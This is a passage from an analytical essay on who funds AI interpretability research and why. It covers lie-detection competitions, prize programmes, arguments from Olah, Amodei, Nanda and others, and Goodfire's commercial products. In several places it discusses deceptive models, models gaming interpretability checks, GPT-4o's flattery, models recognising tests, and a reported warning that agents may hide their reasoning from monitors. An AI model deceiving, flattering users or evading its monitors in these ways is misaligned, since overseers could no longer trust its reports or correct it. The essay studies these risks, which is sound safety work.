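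The second kind of support was a competition run with Cadenza Labs and NDIF, which is based at Northeastern University. Red teams create collections of lies told by language models, and blue teams build detectors to catch them. According to Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, each selected red team received $10,000 and up to $2,000 of computing, plus $15,000 if its collection met an agreed specification. A team could receive at most $27,000, less than a tenth of the smallest grant.

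Blue teams can practise on Liars' Bench, a set of 72,863 labelled examples from four models, but the new collections stay private until after the competition. They have to build general detectors because they don't know exactly what kinds of lie to expect. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* explains that this blinding forces the teams to show that their tools work in practice. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest*, the blue teams' stage in summer 2026, allows both black-box and white-box detectors. The organisers want to know how much access to a model's internals adds:

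value of access = best score with internals − best score without them

If black-box detectors caught 80% of the lies and white-box detectors caught 90%, with the same number of false alarms, access to the model's internals would raise the detection rate on this test by ten percentage points. Anthropic's auditing game could not isolate the effect of that access as clearly, because the successful teams also had the training data.

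Even this practical test needs some theory. The organisers use the philosopher Don Fallis's account of lying, under which a model lies if it states something it believes to be false. To decide what a model believes, they look for answers it gives consistently when it isn't under pressure to lie. Williams and colleagues question whether current models have the mental states that lying requires. If models lack these states, the competition can still show which tools predict contradictory answers, but a good score would not prove that a tool has found a belief.

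### Martian pays for tests and foundations

Martian is offering $1 million in prizes and grants for interpretability research, focused on models that write code. It chose code because researchers can run a program, inspect each step and check whether the result is correct. Writing code is also a major commercial use of language models, so a useful tool would have customers.

The company lists four failings that a sceptic could find in current research:

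- **It doesn't generalise.** Many explanations fit the examples that researchers chose but fail on others.
- **Engineers rarely use it.** Complicated methods often do worse than simple ones at steering a model or detecting harmful intent.
- **Its successes are narrow.** Researchers have explained parts of some models, with no clear route to a complete account.
- **It doesn't scale.** A detailed study of even a tiny model takes a great deal of human work, while companies keep building larger models that use tools and reason at length.

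Martian, an interpretability company, calls these problems hard but tractable. It has an interest in saying so, though it also has reason not to waste its prize money.

Martian first suggests better benchmarks. Some would test whether a method recovers a mechanism that researchers already know is in the model. Others would measure whether a method helps with a practical task, such as finding a hidden flaw, without damaging anything that worked before. Martian objects to "grading on a curve", in which researchers compare a new method only with other interpretability methods, because the best of them may still be useless if all are weak. It wants comparisons with simple alternatives, including probes, reworded prompts and further training.

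Martian considers the field "severely underinvested" in mathematical foundations. It would also fund attempts to define when an explanation is correct, what the basic parts of a network are, and when two explanations are equivalent. It suspects researchers may have focused on the wrong problem by trying to undo superposition.

Belinkov and Nanda, who come from the two communities that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, both reviewed the plans. This suggests that researchers may find it easier to agree on what to test than on how to define the field.

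### Tests come before theory

The three offers can be compared by what they require.

| Offer | Tests | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences grants | Tools should beat methods without access to weights | No particular theory required |
| Lie-detection competition | Blind test on new collections of lies | A working definition of lying |
| Martian prize | Strong benchmarks, with simple methods included | Welcome, preferably with a link to methods or benchmarks |

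These funders mainly ask for agreed tests. Open Philanthropy did something similar in 2025, when it required comparisons with the strongest black-box method. Only Martian also asks for theory, and it prefers definitions that lead to a method or benchmark. Three or four funders are a small sample, and their preferences may change because they all wrote their calls when people were particularly disappointed with sparse autoencoders.

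Their preference makes sense, because a test helps a funder choose between proposals even if the applicants disagree about everything else. But by offering money for good scores, funders are bringing back the standard that Olah hoped to escape, since he wanted researchers to earn credit for understanding a model.

This could leave out some valuable work. Parameter decomposition might resolve several of the field's anomalies, but in 2025 it did not yet work well enough on large models to compete with probes at detecting lies. A researcher developing it could apply for Martian's funding for foundational work, but would have had difficulty getting funding from Schmidt Sciences unless the project also tested the method's effect on deception. Probes, by contrast, already work and take little compute, and Schmidt Sciences describes them as the best current method for detecting deceptive behaviour.

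Agreed tests can also give funders a reason to stop. If the best white-box detector in the competition caught 81% of lies and the best black-box detector 80%, Schmidt Sciences would have clear evidence that access to a model's internals adds little to lie detection. That would weaken the case for the larger investment it has mentioned.

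## The positive case for interpretability, and what happened when it was made

Even if white-box detectors clearly won, Schmidt Sciences would need other reasons to spend more on them. It would need reasons to think that catching lies prevents serious harm, that no cheaper method would prevent it, and that the detectors will be ready before the most dangerous models are. A positive case is an argument that gives such reasons. Several people have made one for interpretability since 2019, and critics have replied in detail.

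### What a positive case has to establish

To make a positive case for interpretability research, an advocate needs to identify a benefit, explain how the research would lead to it, and show that the research has an advantage over cheaper methods and would produce results in time to matter. *How Interpretability Can Be Impactful* (2022) lists other details an advocate should supply, such as how reliable the tools must be, how much they can cost to run, and whether the research could make things worse.

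The invented $1 million project from earlier, with a possible benefit of $50 million and an alternative worth $1.5 million, needed a 3% chance of success. That calculation left out cheaper methods and timing. A fuller rule, in millions of dollars, is

chance of success × chance of arriving in time × (benefit − what a cheaper method would bring anyway) > 1.5

Suppose that a cheaper method would bring $30 million of the $50 million by itself, and that a successful project has an even chance of finishing too late. If p is the chance of success, the funder now needs

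p × 0.5 × 20 > 1.5

so p must be above 15%. If the cheaper method would bring $49 million, the funder should refuse even a project that is certain to succeed on time, because it would add only $1 million.

### Four uses for a network people can read

*Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* lists four uses that Olah saw for interpretability in 2019, in his order of importance.

The first proposed use was auditing, in which a developer would examine a model's internals before release and train a new model if the first had learned something dangerous. Olah compared this to a mulligan, a free second shot in golf. He thought it could help a lot as long as the model was not trying to deceive the tools.

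Olah also hoped that better tools would let researchers design models deliberately, by working out why one model succeeds and using that knowledge to build the next. Most researchers at the time improved their models by trying many techniques and keeping whatever scored well. He expected attitudes to change too, and used bridges as an analogy. People who have only seen bridges made from piles of wood may see nothing wrong with a bigger pile, but once they have watched an engineer analyse a bridge, they will worry about one that nobody has analysed.

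Interpretability could also let developers give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, as well as on the answer itself. But the model could learn to pass the interpretability tool's checks without reasoning any better.

The last use Olah proposed for interpretability was to treat models as microscopes. People would train a model to predict data, never let it act in the world, and study what it had learned. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give linguists access to its knowledge of language rather than translations. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with AI agents, which act for themselves, so he mostly bet on the other uses.

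By 2026 someone was paying for each of these four benefits. Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations before releasing it. Goodfire said its February funding round would pay for using interpretability to design models. It was also using probes during training and working with partners on scientific discovery. But a funder cannot simply add the four benefits together, because using a probe in training can make it a less reliable test of the finished model.

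Two years later, Olah explained the advantage over ordinary testing more clearly in *Interpretability* (2021), which separates safety problems that testers can anticipate from those that nobody has thought of. Testing and human feedback may fix the first kind, but nobody writes tests for the second. Software engineers can sometimes find such problems by reading the code, and Olah wanted auditors to be able to do the same with a neural network. His example was CLIP, in which researchers found neurons related to pregnancy, parental status, mental health and religion. Most work on bias had focused on a few categories such as race and gender, so testers might not have checked these other topics.

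*Transparency and AGI safety* proposes another benefit. If people understood how current models work, they could better predict how capable larger ones will become, and therefore how much to spend on safety now. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who has taught courses on AI safety, disagrees in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), arguing that interpretability usually explains discoveries after other methods have made them. For example, researchers who measure a model's performance throughout training can see it suddenly learn to copy repeated sequences. Interpretability then links the improvement to particular components, called induction heads, but Segerie doesn't see how this helps anyone forecast the next surprise.

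### Murphy imagines the best outcomes

*Interpretability Research for the Most Important Century* (Murphy, 2022) answered a question from Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had asked which well-defined research activities were particularly likely to help make advanced AI safe. Because he helped run a large funder, a convincing answer could have led to grants.

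Karnofsky suggested imagining what each line of research would achieve if it went as well as possible. Murphy described seven such outcomes for interpretability, ranging from a full understanding of any network to more modest tools. In one, researchers find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a model lies. They can then ask the model about its goals and know whether its answers are honest.

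Even a perfect lie detector would not force a model to answer. Murphy suggests addressing this with a debate between two copies of the model, in which each can win by revealing what the other conceals. This should work if the copies care only about winning the debate. If they have longer-term goals, both might refuse to answer. The researchers would then know that the model had some long-term goal, but not what it was.

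Murphy also argued that many other safety proposals depend on interpretability. He relied on Evan Hubinger's review of 11 proposals for building safe AI, which he read as showing that all 11 need tools for seeing inside a model. *Transparency and AGI safety* summarizes the same review more cautiously, saying that each proposal needs either enough interpretability or a model that optimizes only for its immediate task. If the cautious summary is right, research on training such models could substitute for interpretability, and the two compete for money.

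Imagining the best outcome shows how much success would be worth, but not how likely it is. Murphy gave reasons for doubt, including that a lie detector with 99% accuracy might still be too unreliable when the stakes are so high. A very large benefit can justify a small grant even if success is very unlikely. If success were worth $50 billion, the $1 million project would be worth funding under the simple rule with only a 0.003% chance of success. But advocates of rival safety methods can claim the same $50 billion, so a funder choosing between them still has to compare odds, costs and timing.

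### Amodei's race against more capable AI

When Amodei published his essay in April 2025, he thought recent results had given interpretability a real chance of success. He has in mind an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably find a wide range of flaws, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after treatment.

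He also expects such a scan to help settle arguments. He writes that nobody has caught a model thinking deceitful, power-hungry thoughts in real use, so the debate rests on theory that some people find convincing and others laughable. Evidence from inside a model could persuade people to act. It could also show that some fears are exaggerated, in which case funders might reasonably spend less.

Amodei admits that there is a gap between cataloguing a model's concepts and making the model safer. Anthropic's auditing game was an early attempt to close this gap, and he notes that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

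The weakest part of his case is the timing. Anthropic aims to detect most problems reliably by 2027, but Amodei would bet on a true MRI for very advanced AI only within five to ten years, by about 2030 to 2035. He thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If so, the complete tool might come three to nine years after the models it is most needed for. He therefore calls progress in interpretability a race, though he adds that every partial advance helps.

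More research money is one way to narrow this gap. Amodei also wants export controls on chips to China. If these gave democracies a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it to let interpretability catch up before building the most powerful systems. A funder who accepts his argument could therefore support work on export controls instead of interpretability research.

Amodei's essay gives different groups different reasons to invest in interpretability. He tells academics that much of the work is basic science and doesn't require huge computing resources. He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability and warns that Anthropic will try to use it to gain a commercial advantage. He writes that competitors who don't want that to happen should invest too.

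This last appeal addresses a free-rider problem. If one company publishes a good method for finding dangerous flaws, every company can use it, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for the research. Fear of losing customers gives companies a reason to fund it themselves, even if they do not share Amodei's worries. But it also gives them a reason to keep their methods secret, which would reduce the benefit to everyone else.

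### Whether looking inside would catch a deceptive model

Segerie considered detecting deception the main motive for interpretability research, but he thought it was out of reach in 2023. Hubinger had described eight levels of progress in interpretability, and only the top two offered some protection against deceptive models. Segerie thought researchers had reached only level two.

A dangerous model might also contain nothing suspicious. Segerie quotes Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, but might still take the chance if it came. An auditor also cannot simply list a model's features and remove the dangerous ones, because a feature that responds to guns may mean only that the model can recognise a gun.

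Neel Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He reasoned that a clever model could say whatever its testers wanted to hear, but that faking its internal activity would be much harder. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) now thinks this argument judges black-box methods by a strict standard that it doesn't apply to interpretability. Current interpretability tools introduce errors, and even a good tool can miss something. Finding evidence of deception is much easier than proving that a model contains none.

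In the comments on Nanda's post, a reader suggested a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever was hidden in the rest. Another commenter replied that, as far as he knew, no explanation had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. Nanda added that researchers might also have misunderstood some of the 99.9%.

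Nanda originally presented his post as a reply to Amodei, then corrected this because Amodei had not claimed that interpretability was the only reliable path. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about what success would look like. Amodei hopes for a reliable scan, while Nanda expects one imperfect safeguard among several. Nanda still considers interpretability worth investing in because it could help with dangerous systems less capable than superintelligence, even if it never works on superintelligence itself. A funder who accepts this more modest goal would expect a smaller benefit but a higher chance of success.

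Chris Potts, the Stanford researcher who later criticised Cammarata's essay, is more optimistic about the field but makes a similar concession in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), which calls the lack of safety results the hardest objection to answer. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that began flattering its users excessively. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used the model's internals at any stage.

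Potts also said that if his livelihood depended on judging whether a model was safe, he would spend heavily on teams of people and AI systems that try to make the model misbehave. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects those tests to fail eventually as models face higher-stakes situations.

Later that year, researchers came close to the missing success story when they used steering to partly repair tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise. This is one case at a company already committed to interpretability, but a model recognising its tests is the kind of failure that Potts wanted to prepare for.

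### Side effects and basic science

Segerie also argues that interpretability could do harm. People might trust a model because researchers seem to understand it, and companies might use safety research to make risky projects look respectable. Discoveries about how networks function can also help developers build more capable ones. He thinks these discoveries will be easier to use for improving capabilities than for improving safety, because developers can measure a model's speed or accuracy much more clearly than its safety.

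One of Segerie's examples is that understanding induction heads led to better network designs. Potts uses the same example to defend the field against sceptics who think it never improves models. He also notes that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining image models to find a better image classifier. Such results can strengthen the case for funding interpretability at an AI company, which wants better models, but weaken it at a philanthropy that hopes to slow AI down.

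According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah accepted that interpretability would probably speed up AI but expected the benefits to outweigh this. He thought acceleration was mainly a risk if people who understood their models could design better ones than automated search could, but in that case developers would also have moved towards building models they understand. If automated search kept producing better models, interpretability would speed up AI less but would still be useful for auditing.

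Others think it is a mistake to demand a stated benefit. One reader replied to Segerie's essay that interpretability is the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this is enough to justify it. The reader argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it. A critic of Google DeepMind's change of direction made the same point, saying that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Someone else in that discussion answered that the vast majority of progress comes from less dramatic improvements.

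The comparison with electricity is a good reason to fund some research that has no clear use. But a funder can't use it to decide how much to spend, or whether to choose interpretability over another promising science. Advocates who rely on it are also picking from history's successes, since research that led nowhere rarely becomes a famous example.

### Cheaper methods that compete for the same money

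Safety funders can buy several alternatives to interpretability. Nanda suggests these black-box methods:

- Use a second model to read the first one's written reasoning and look for suspicious intentions.
- Edit the written reasoning, for example so that the model thinks it has concluded that nobody is testing it.
- Put the same question to many copies of a model that cannot communicate, and look for inconsistent answers.
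- Train the model further to make it more truthful, or to give it false beliefs that might trick it into revealing itself.
- Set traps in which the model appears to have a chance to misbehave unnoticed.

Reading a model's reasoning is attractive because the model writes it in ordinary language, which a reviewer can understand without a sparse autoencoder. Nanda thought this approach would probably bring quicker results than interpretability. He accepted that the text can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. But on tasks near the limit of its ability, the model probably has to write down intermediate steps, so important information should appear in the text.

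Segerie relied on a similar argument. He expected that the first AI systems with roughly human abilities would need to reason in writing to plan a catastrophe effectively. Fabien Roger, who developed this idea, gave a 20% chance that such systems would reason in text that people can mostly follow, while Segerie put the chance nearer 60%. Segerie also wanted regulation and training methods that would keep the systems' reasoning readable.

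A weaker method can still be worth buying if it catches different problems. Suppose that reading the written reasoning catches a fraction a of dangerous plans, a probe catches a fraction b, and whether one method misses a plan has no bearing on whether the other does. Then

extra plans caught by adding the probe = (1 − a) × b

If reading catches 70% and the probe catches 40% (both invented figures), and their errors are independent, the probe adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 percentage points, for a total of 82%. If the probe catches only plans that the readers would have found anyway, it adds nothing. Nanda values interpretability partly because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods.

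*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects to this way of choosing research. Interpretability has costs that black-box methods don't, yet funders and researchers compare their results directly. The projects that score well survive, and these may not be the ones that produced the most understanding. A funder who only wants to catch dangerous plans has no reason to make allowances for the extra costs, but a direct comparison is the wrong measure for a funder who also values understanding.

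### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

OpenAI gave advocates of interpretability a new argument in September 2026, when it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that AI agents might now be able to hide their visible reasoning, which could let them mislead their monitors about what they were doing. The warning doesn't establish how often, if ever, agents do this.

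If reading catches fewer dangerous plans, the case for funding interpretability gets stronger, because a probe adds more even if the probe itself hasn't improved. In the invented example, suppose the fraction caught by reading falls from 70% to 30%. The probe now adds 0.7 × 0.4 = 28 percentage points instead of 12, but the two methods together catch only 58% of dangerous plans, down from 82%.

AI control research, which tries to limit the damage a model could do even if it is trying to cause harm, could also receive some of the money that monitoring loses. One commenter on Nanda's post who works on control thought future models might well reason in a form that people cannot read, and his group's research had basically assumed that written reasoning would be unavailable.

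It is also uncertain whether internal activity would remain easier to trust than the written reasoning. Another commenter argued that it would, because companies work hard to make a model's answers sound friendly, which could teach the model to say nice things whatever its intentions. Academic experiments put much less of this pressure on models, so they may make black-box methods look better than they are. But the advantage of internal activity could shrink if developers also start training models on it, as Goodfire does with probes.

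The warning also implies that developers need interpretability tools sooner. If monitors already can't rely on written reasoning, tools that arrive in 2030 will be several years late. This favours probes and steering, which researchers can use now, over a complete account of how a network works.

### What payers did before and after Amodei's essay

If making the positive case for interpretability increases funding, funders should behave differently after reading it. Amodei's essay is the best test of this, because he runs a large AI company and asked specific funders to do more.

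| Payer | Before the essay | In the same month or later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Interpretability research since its founding | $1 million for Goodfire |
| Google DeepMind | Research on sparse autoencoders | Dropped ambitious reverse-engineering in late 2025 |
| OpenAI | Some interpretability research | Talks with Goodfire in summer 2026; agreement in November |
| Venture investors | $7 million for Goodfire | $50 million in April 2025; $150 million in February 2026 |
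| Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving | Calls that included interpretability in 2021 and 2025 | $160 million for Timaeus and Resolution by 2026 |

Most of the sums rose, but Anthropic's investment cannot be a response to the essay, because Amodei wrote that the company was already investing in interpretability start-ups. He had also made interpretability central to Anthropic's direction when he helped found it, and Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, had commented on his draft. The essay and the investment probably both came from a belief Amodei had held for years. IT之家 reports that he described the investment as a sign of how much Anthropic valued mechanistic interpretability.

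The essay could have influenced Goodfire's larger round, $150 million in February 2026, but investors were funding many new AI laboratories at the time, and a research company didn't need Amodei's help to raise that much. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports that 29 such laboratories raised $23 billion over about two years, an average of nearly $800 million each. Fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product.

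What happened at Google DeepMind is evidence against a strong effect. Amodei had urged the company to put more resources into interpretability, but by the end of the year its interpretability team had given up the kind of ambitious work he was most excited about. The team's budget may still have grown.

OpenAI's behaviour fits the essay's appeal to competitors better. IT之家 reports that Goodfire's researchers will look for problems during training that traditional monitoring might miss, which is the advantage claimed in the positive case. But OpenAI's talks with Goodfire began more than a year after the essay, and The Information's reports suggest other explanations, such as the security incidents and Altman's interest in Cammarata's work. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce at the same time, so it was buying several kinds of outside assessment, much as Nanda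 recommends, rather than relying on interpretability alone.

The American government's AI Action Plan also backed interpretability research, three months after the essay.

Much of the field's growth came earlier. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in 2025, says the field grew from a handful of researchers five years earlier to hundreds. *The Story So Far* describes how tens of millions of dollars entered the field while people were excited about sparse autoencoders, before the disappointments of 2024 and 2025. These funders may have responded to older versions of the positive case, to the results themselves, or to both.

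A better test would compare interpretability with other kinds of safety research at the same funder. If a philanthropy doubled its grants for both after the essay, the essay probably made little difference. If it doubled only its interpretability grants, persuasion would be a more likely explanation, though a new research result could have had the same effect. The strongest evidence would be a funder with no previous interest in interpretability naming the argument as its reason for funding it. No funder in the table is known to have done this, and no grant is known to have resulted from Murphy's series.

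There is better evidence that positive cases influence which research funders support. Open Philanthropy used Olah's text as the interpretability section of its 2021 call for proposals, and so told applicants that it preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a network to a looser account of the whole. It had already decided to include the subject, so Olah's argument shaped the grants without necessarily increasing the total. He thought a demonstration would do more to increase total funding. He wrote that fully understanding one modern network "might make society much more willing to invest". Nobody has yet fully understood a modern language model, so his prediction remains untested.

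The positive case for interpretability may also increase spending by attracting researchers. Segerie found that 14 of the 16 final projects at one AI safety training programme in June 2023 were about interpretability, and that hackathons on the subject drew about three times as many participants as others. He regretted this and had begun steering students toward other topics. But people who train in interpretability then apply for grants and jobs in it, which can raise spending even if funders are no more willing to pay than before.

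## Commercial value as a reason to pay

A company can pay for interpretability research without accepting any of the safety arguments for it, because the research might also make money. Goodfire's investors are betting that it will. Some people in AI safety suspect that commercial demand is the real reason interpretability became so popular in their field.

### Four ways interpretability could pay

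Interpretability could bring a company better models, products to sell, a better reputation or easier recruitment.

A developer that knows why a model fails may be able to fix it more cheaply. When Goodfire announced its first funding round in 2024, it claimed its methods could reduce the need for retraining and trial-and-error rewording of prompts. It cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence of unintended model behaviour. The survey suggests that many companies have trouble with their models, but not that they would rather pay for interpretability than for more testing.

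Companies can sell interpretability products to customers who don't build AI models. A retailer might buy a probe that detects private data, and a medical laboratory might pay for new findings extracted from a model trained on biological data.

A company can benefit from interpretability research that never produces a useful tool. Published safety work can make the company look responsible to regulators and attract researchers who care about safety. Interpretability projects also give junior staff practice in running experiments on neural networks, which they can use in other jobs at the company.

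Keeping research secret may protect a company's lead over competitors, but secret research does nothing for the company's reputation and little to help it recruit. A company's mix of motives for funding research therefore affects how much of that research outsiders can use.

### Results that every company can use

Suppose a new method would cost $10 million to develop and would then be worth $8 million to each of five AI companies. (These figures are invented.) The total benefit is $40 million, four times the cost. But a company that pays for the method and publishes it spends $10 million to gain $8 million, so each company would rather wait for another to do it. In general, a company that cares only about profit will pay when

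share of the benefit it keeps × total benefit > cost

Here each company keeps 20% of the benefit and would need more than 25%.

Published methods spread quickly. Anthropic's researchers recently introduced the Jacobian Lens, which reads a model's activations at a given layer and shows which words the model is leaning towards before it writes anything. Fireworks AI, another company, then adapted it to two open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-9B, without having to invent the method itself.

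A company may still pay if it gets something its competitors don't. If a year's head start brought the inventor an extra $3 million in sales, its gain would be $11 million and the project would be profitable. Publishing could also make the project profitable if it saved the company $3 million in recruitment. Some of the benefit is also hard to copy, because a probe trained on one model's activations will not usually work on another's. A competitor that reads the paper still has to collect examples and train its own.

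A specialist supplier can solve the problem differently, by developing the method and selling it to all five companies. If it charges each one $3 million, it collects $15 million for a $10 million project, and each customer still comes out $5 million ahead. Goodfire's managers seem to have reasoned this way when they turned down a sale to OpenAI. IT之家 reports that they thought selling to several AI developers might be worth more in the long run.

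A supplier has to keep something back, since nobody will pay for what is already free. Goodfire has given away sparse autoencoders that it trained for two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, saying it wanted to speed up research in the field. This doesn't necessarily hurt its business, because people who learn to use the free autoencoders may later pay for a platform that is easier to use.

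### The space race as an analogy

In *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), the blogger plex argued that commercial demand had shaped AI safety research more than the researchers realised. The argument has three steps:

1. The space race took 4.4% of the American federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, which helps explain the spending.
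2. Interpretability makes up a growing part of AI alignment research. It could also show developers where a network is inefficient and help them judge whether a new technique has improved it.
3. Interpretability is therefore popular partly because it helps companies build better products, even if the researchers believe they are working purely on safety.

Readers first challenged the history. One pointed out that less than half of Apollo's budget went on launch vehicles and a similar amount went on spacecraft, which are little use for delivering nuclear weapons. NASA also often adapted existing military rockets, rather than the military adapting NASA's. Another reader noted that satellites had plausible military uses too. plex accepted that most of NASA's work probably had no direct use in war, but still thought its budget would have been far smaller without the overlap with national security.

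Another objection was that the United States wanted to win the race to impress neutral countries. If so, the analogy still works, but the motive is different. The Moon landings would then resemble research that a company pays for for the sake of its own reputation, whether or not the research improves the product.

For the second step, plex gave the example of Hyena, a network design meant to process long texts with less computation than a standard transformer. Its designers had used mechanistic interpretability benchmarks to evaluate it. A critic replied that a paper introducing a new technique is poor evidence that the technique is good, and that, to the critic's knowledge, nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major advance in AI capabilities that would not have happened otherwise.

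Someone else expected that Olah's work had improved many people's decisions by influencing how they think about neural networks. They compared it to a popular linear algebra textbook, which has probably helped machine learning researchers although nobody can name a result that depends on it. But this kind of influence would only weakly support plex's conclusion, because a single company has little reason to fund a benefit that spreads across the whole industry.

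Even if the first two steps are true, the third doesn't follow, because interpretability could be useful for building products without companies funding it for that reason. In a later review of the essay, plex stood by the claims that interpretability is not enough to make AI safe and could strongly boost capabilities, but acknowledged that readers had suggested other reasons for the field's popularity.

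### Other reasons for its popularity

One commenter doubted that mechanistic interpretability gets much more funding because it is a good commercial bet, and guessed that direct commercial reasons explain the funding for less than half of the safety staff at AI companies who work, at least officially, on preventing AI takeover. The guess was based on personal experience, and the commenter didn't explain the reasoning. Less than half could still be a large share, such as 40%.

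A rival commercial explanation is that interpretability trains people for well-paid engineering jobs. On this view, young researchers choose the field partly to improve their job prospects, and companies like to support it because they know how to judge the work and may later move the researchers to other teams. Other commenters found the claim about young researchers plausible but doubted that Google DeepMind hires interpretability researchers in the hope of turning them into capabilities researchers. One commenter thought this might be an explicit motive for some junior hiring at Anthropic.

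Students' career plans only increase the supply of good applications, while a company that expects to gain engineers is more willing to pay. The evidence in the discussion is better for the claim about students' career plans.

Laboratories may also fund interpretability without a commercial motive. It offers well-defined projects with quick feedback, while many other approaches to alignment involve vague problems and years without visible progress. Managers with a background in machine learning can recognise good interpretability work. Before a method has clear commercial results, a laboratory's choices may depend heavily on which ideas its research leaders like and whether it has a good researcher free to pursue them. This fits Google DeepMind's change of direction in 2025, which followed the team's judgement of its results.

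Some supporters of this explanation emphasised its uncomfortable implication that funders may be choosing interpretability because progress is easy to see there, even if the more important problems are elsewhere.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is a more systematic attempt to work out companies' motives. It covers the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, sorted by approach. Because companies keep some research private, it also assesses their incentives to pursue each approach, considering reputation, the burden of regulation and whether the work would make their models more useful. It identifies three approaches, none of them mechanistic interpretability, with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives: multi-agent safety, safety by design, and model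 organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it.

This snapshot ends just before Goodfire announced its first funding round, when hardly anyone was selling interpretability. Part of its forecast also soon became outdated, since Anthropic's 2025 auditing game used a model organism. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* has no separate category for interpretability, so it can't show whether the field's share has grown.

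The study was meant to find research that might progress slowly without money from governments, philanthropies or universities. A philanthropy that reasons this way would see strong commercial demand as a reason against funding interpretability. Growth in company spending could therefore lead some philanthropies to spend less.

### What Goodfire sells

The commenters in 2024 were mostly discussing a field without customers. Goodfire has since become the clearest test of whether customers exist.

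In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, the investor Roelof Botha asked Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, why people would need to understand neural networks when they used medicines and simple forms of propulsion before they understood the chemistry or physics. Ho conceded that developers can get very far by treating AI as a black box. But he said that steam engines also worked before anyone understood thermodynamics, that some of them blew up, and that the later science made engines safer and better. The commercial case is therefore strongest where a failure would be very expensive. Ho's examples were running a power grid and making large investment decisions.

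Goodfire's first main product was Ember. In *Goodfire Ember*, Balsam, Deng and colleagues (2024) thanked three early partners: the Japanese company Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. Apollo is a safety organisation, and Goodfire worked with Haize Labs on adjusting features to expose a model's weaknesses. At least some of the early interest therefore came from people already concerned with AI safety.

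Rakuten wanted to catch customers' personal information in text before passing the text to outside suppliers. Latent Space reports that Rakuten uses an interpretability-based detector for this in its live service. The detector had to work in English and Japanese, and for privacy reasons Goodfire couldn't train it on real customer data. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, then trained some probes on the resulting features and others directly on the model's activations. Such probes are fast and cheap to run because they reuse calculations the model has already made. The alternative is often to run a second large model on everything the first one handles.

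Goodfire also works with scientific organisations, including the Mayo Clinic and Arc Institute. According to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), the company studied a Prima Mente model that reads epigenetic data, the chemical marks that affect how genes behave. By working out what the model relied on, Goodfire identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. In its funding announcement, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. SVDaily also quotes Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of Arc Institute, crediting Goodfire's tools with finding new biological concepts in Evo 2, a model of DNA.

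This is close to Olah's idea of using models as microscopes. He doubted that models used this way could compete with AI agents, but in biology they may not have to, because a model that predicts disease from DNA is valuable partly for the reasons behind its predictions.

Goodfire's current platform, Silico, has versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with the company's technology chief, Dan Balsam, describes a machine learning research agent that costs $1,000 a month. At that price, Goodfire would need about 4,200 year-round subscriptions to bring in $50 million a year, roughly its yearly spending if its latest funding round lasts three years. Larger contracts could bring in much more, but Goodfire's revenue is not public.

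### Using interpretability to design models

Goodfire's largest ambition is to change how developers train models. The company complains in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that training is guess-and-check. Developers train a model, test it, adjust the data or the rewards, and try again. Goodfire wants to see what a model is about to learn from each example and then choose which lessons to keep.

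Its illustration is a text in which a model does simple maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve the model's maths but would also teach it to talk like a pirate. To separate the lessons, researchers start with the gradient, g, which shows how training would push the model's activations. For each sparse autoencoder feature, with its pattern d and strength f, they compute

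effect on the feature = average over the text of f × (d·g)

A large value means the example would strongly affect that feature. Someone could then ask for the maths without the pirate talk, and a program would use the features' labels to decide which changes to block.

Deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns the same habit another way. Goodfire says other methods avoid this problem, and it has tried one of them on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. In this method, a probe detects hallucinations and penalises them during training. Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* explains that the main trick is to have the probe read a frozen copy of the model, not the version in training. The model can't escape the penalty by rearranging its activations, so it should be easier for it to stop hallucinating. Goodfire reports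 that this held up over billions of tokens of training and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the finished model.

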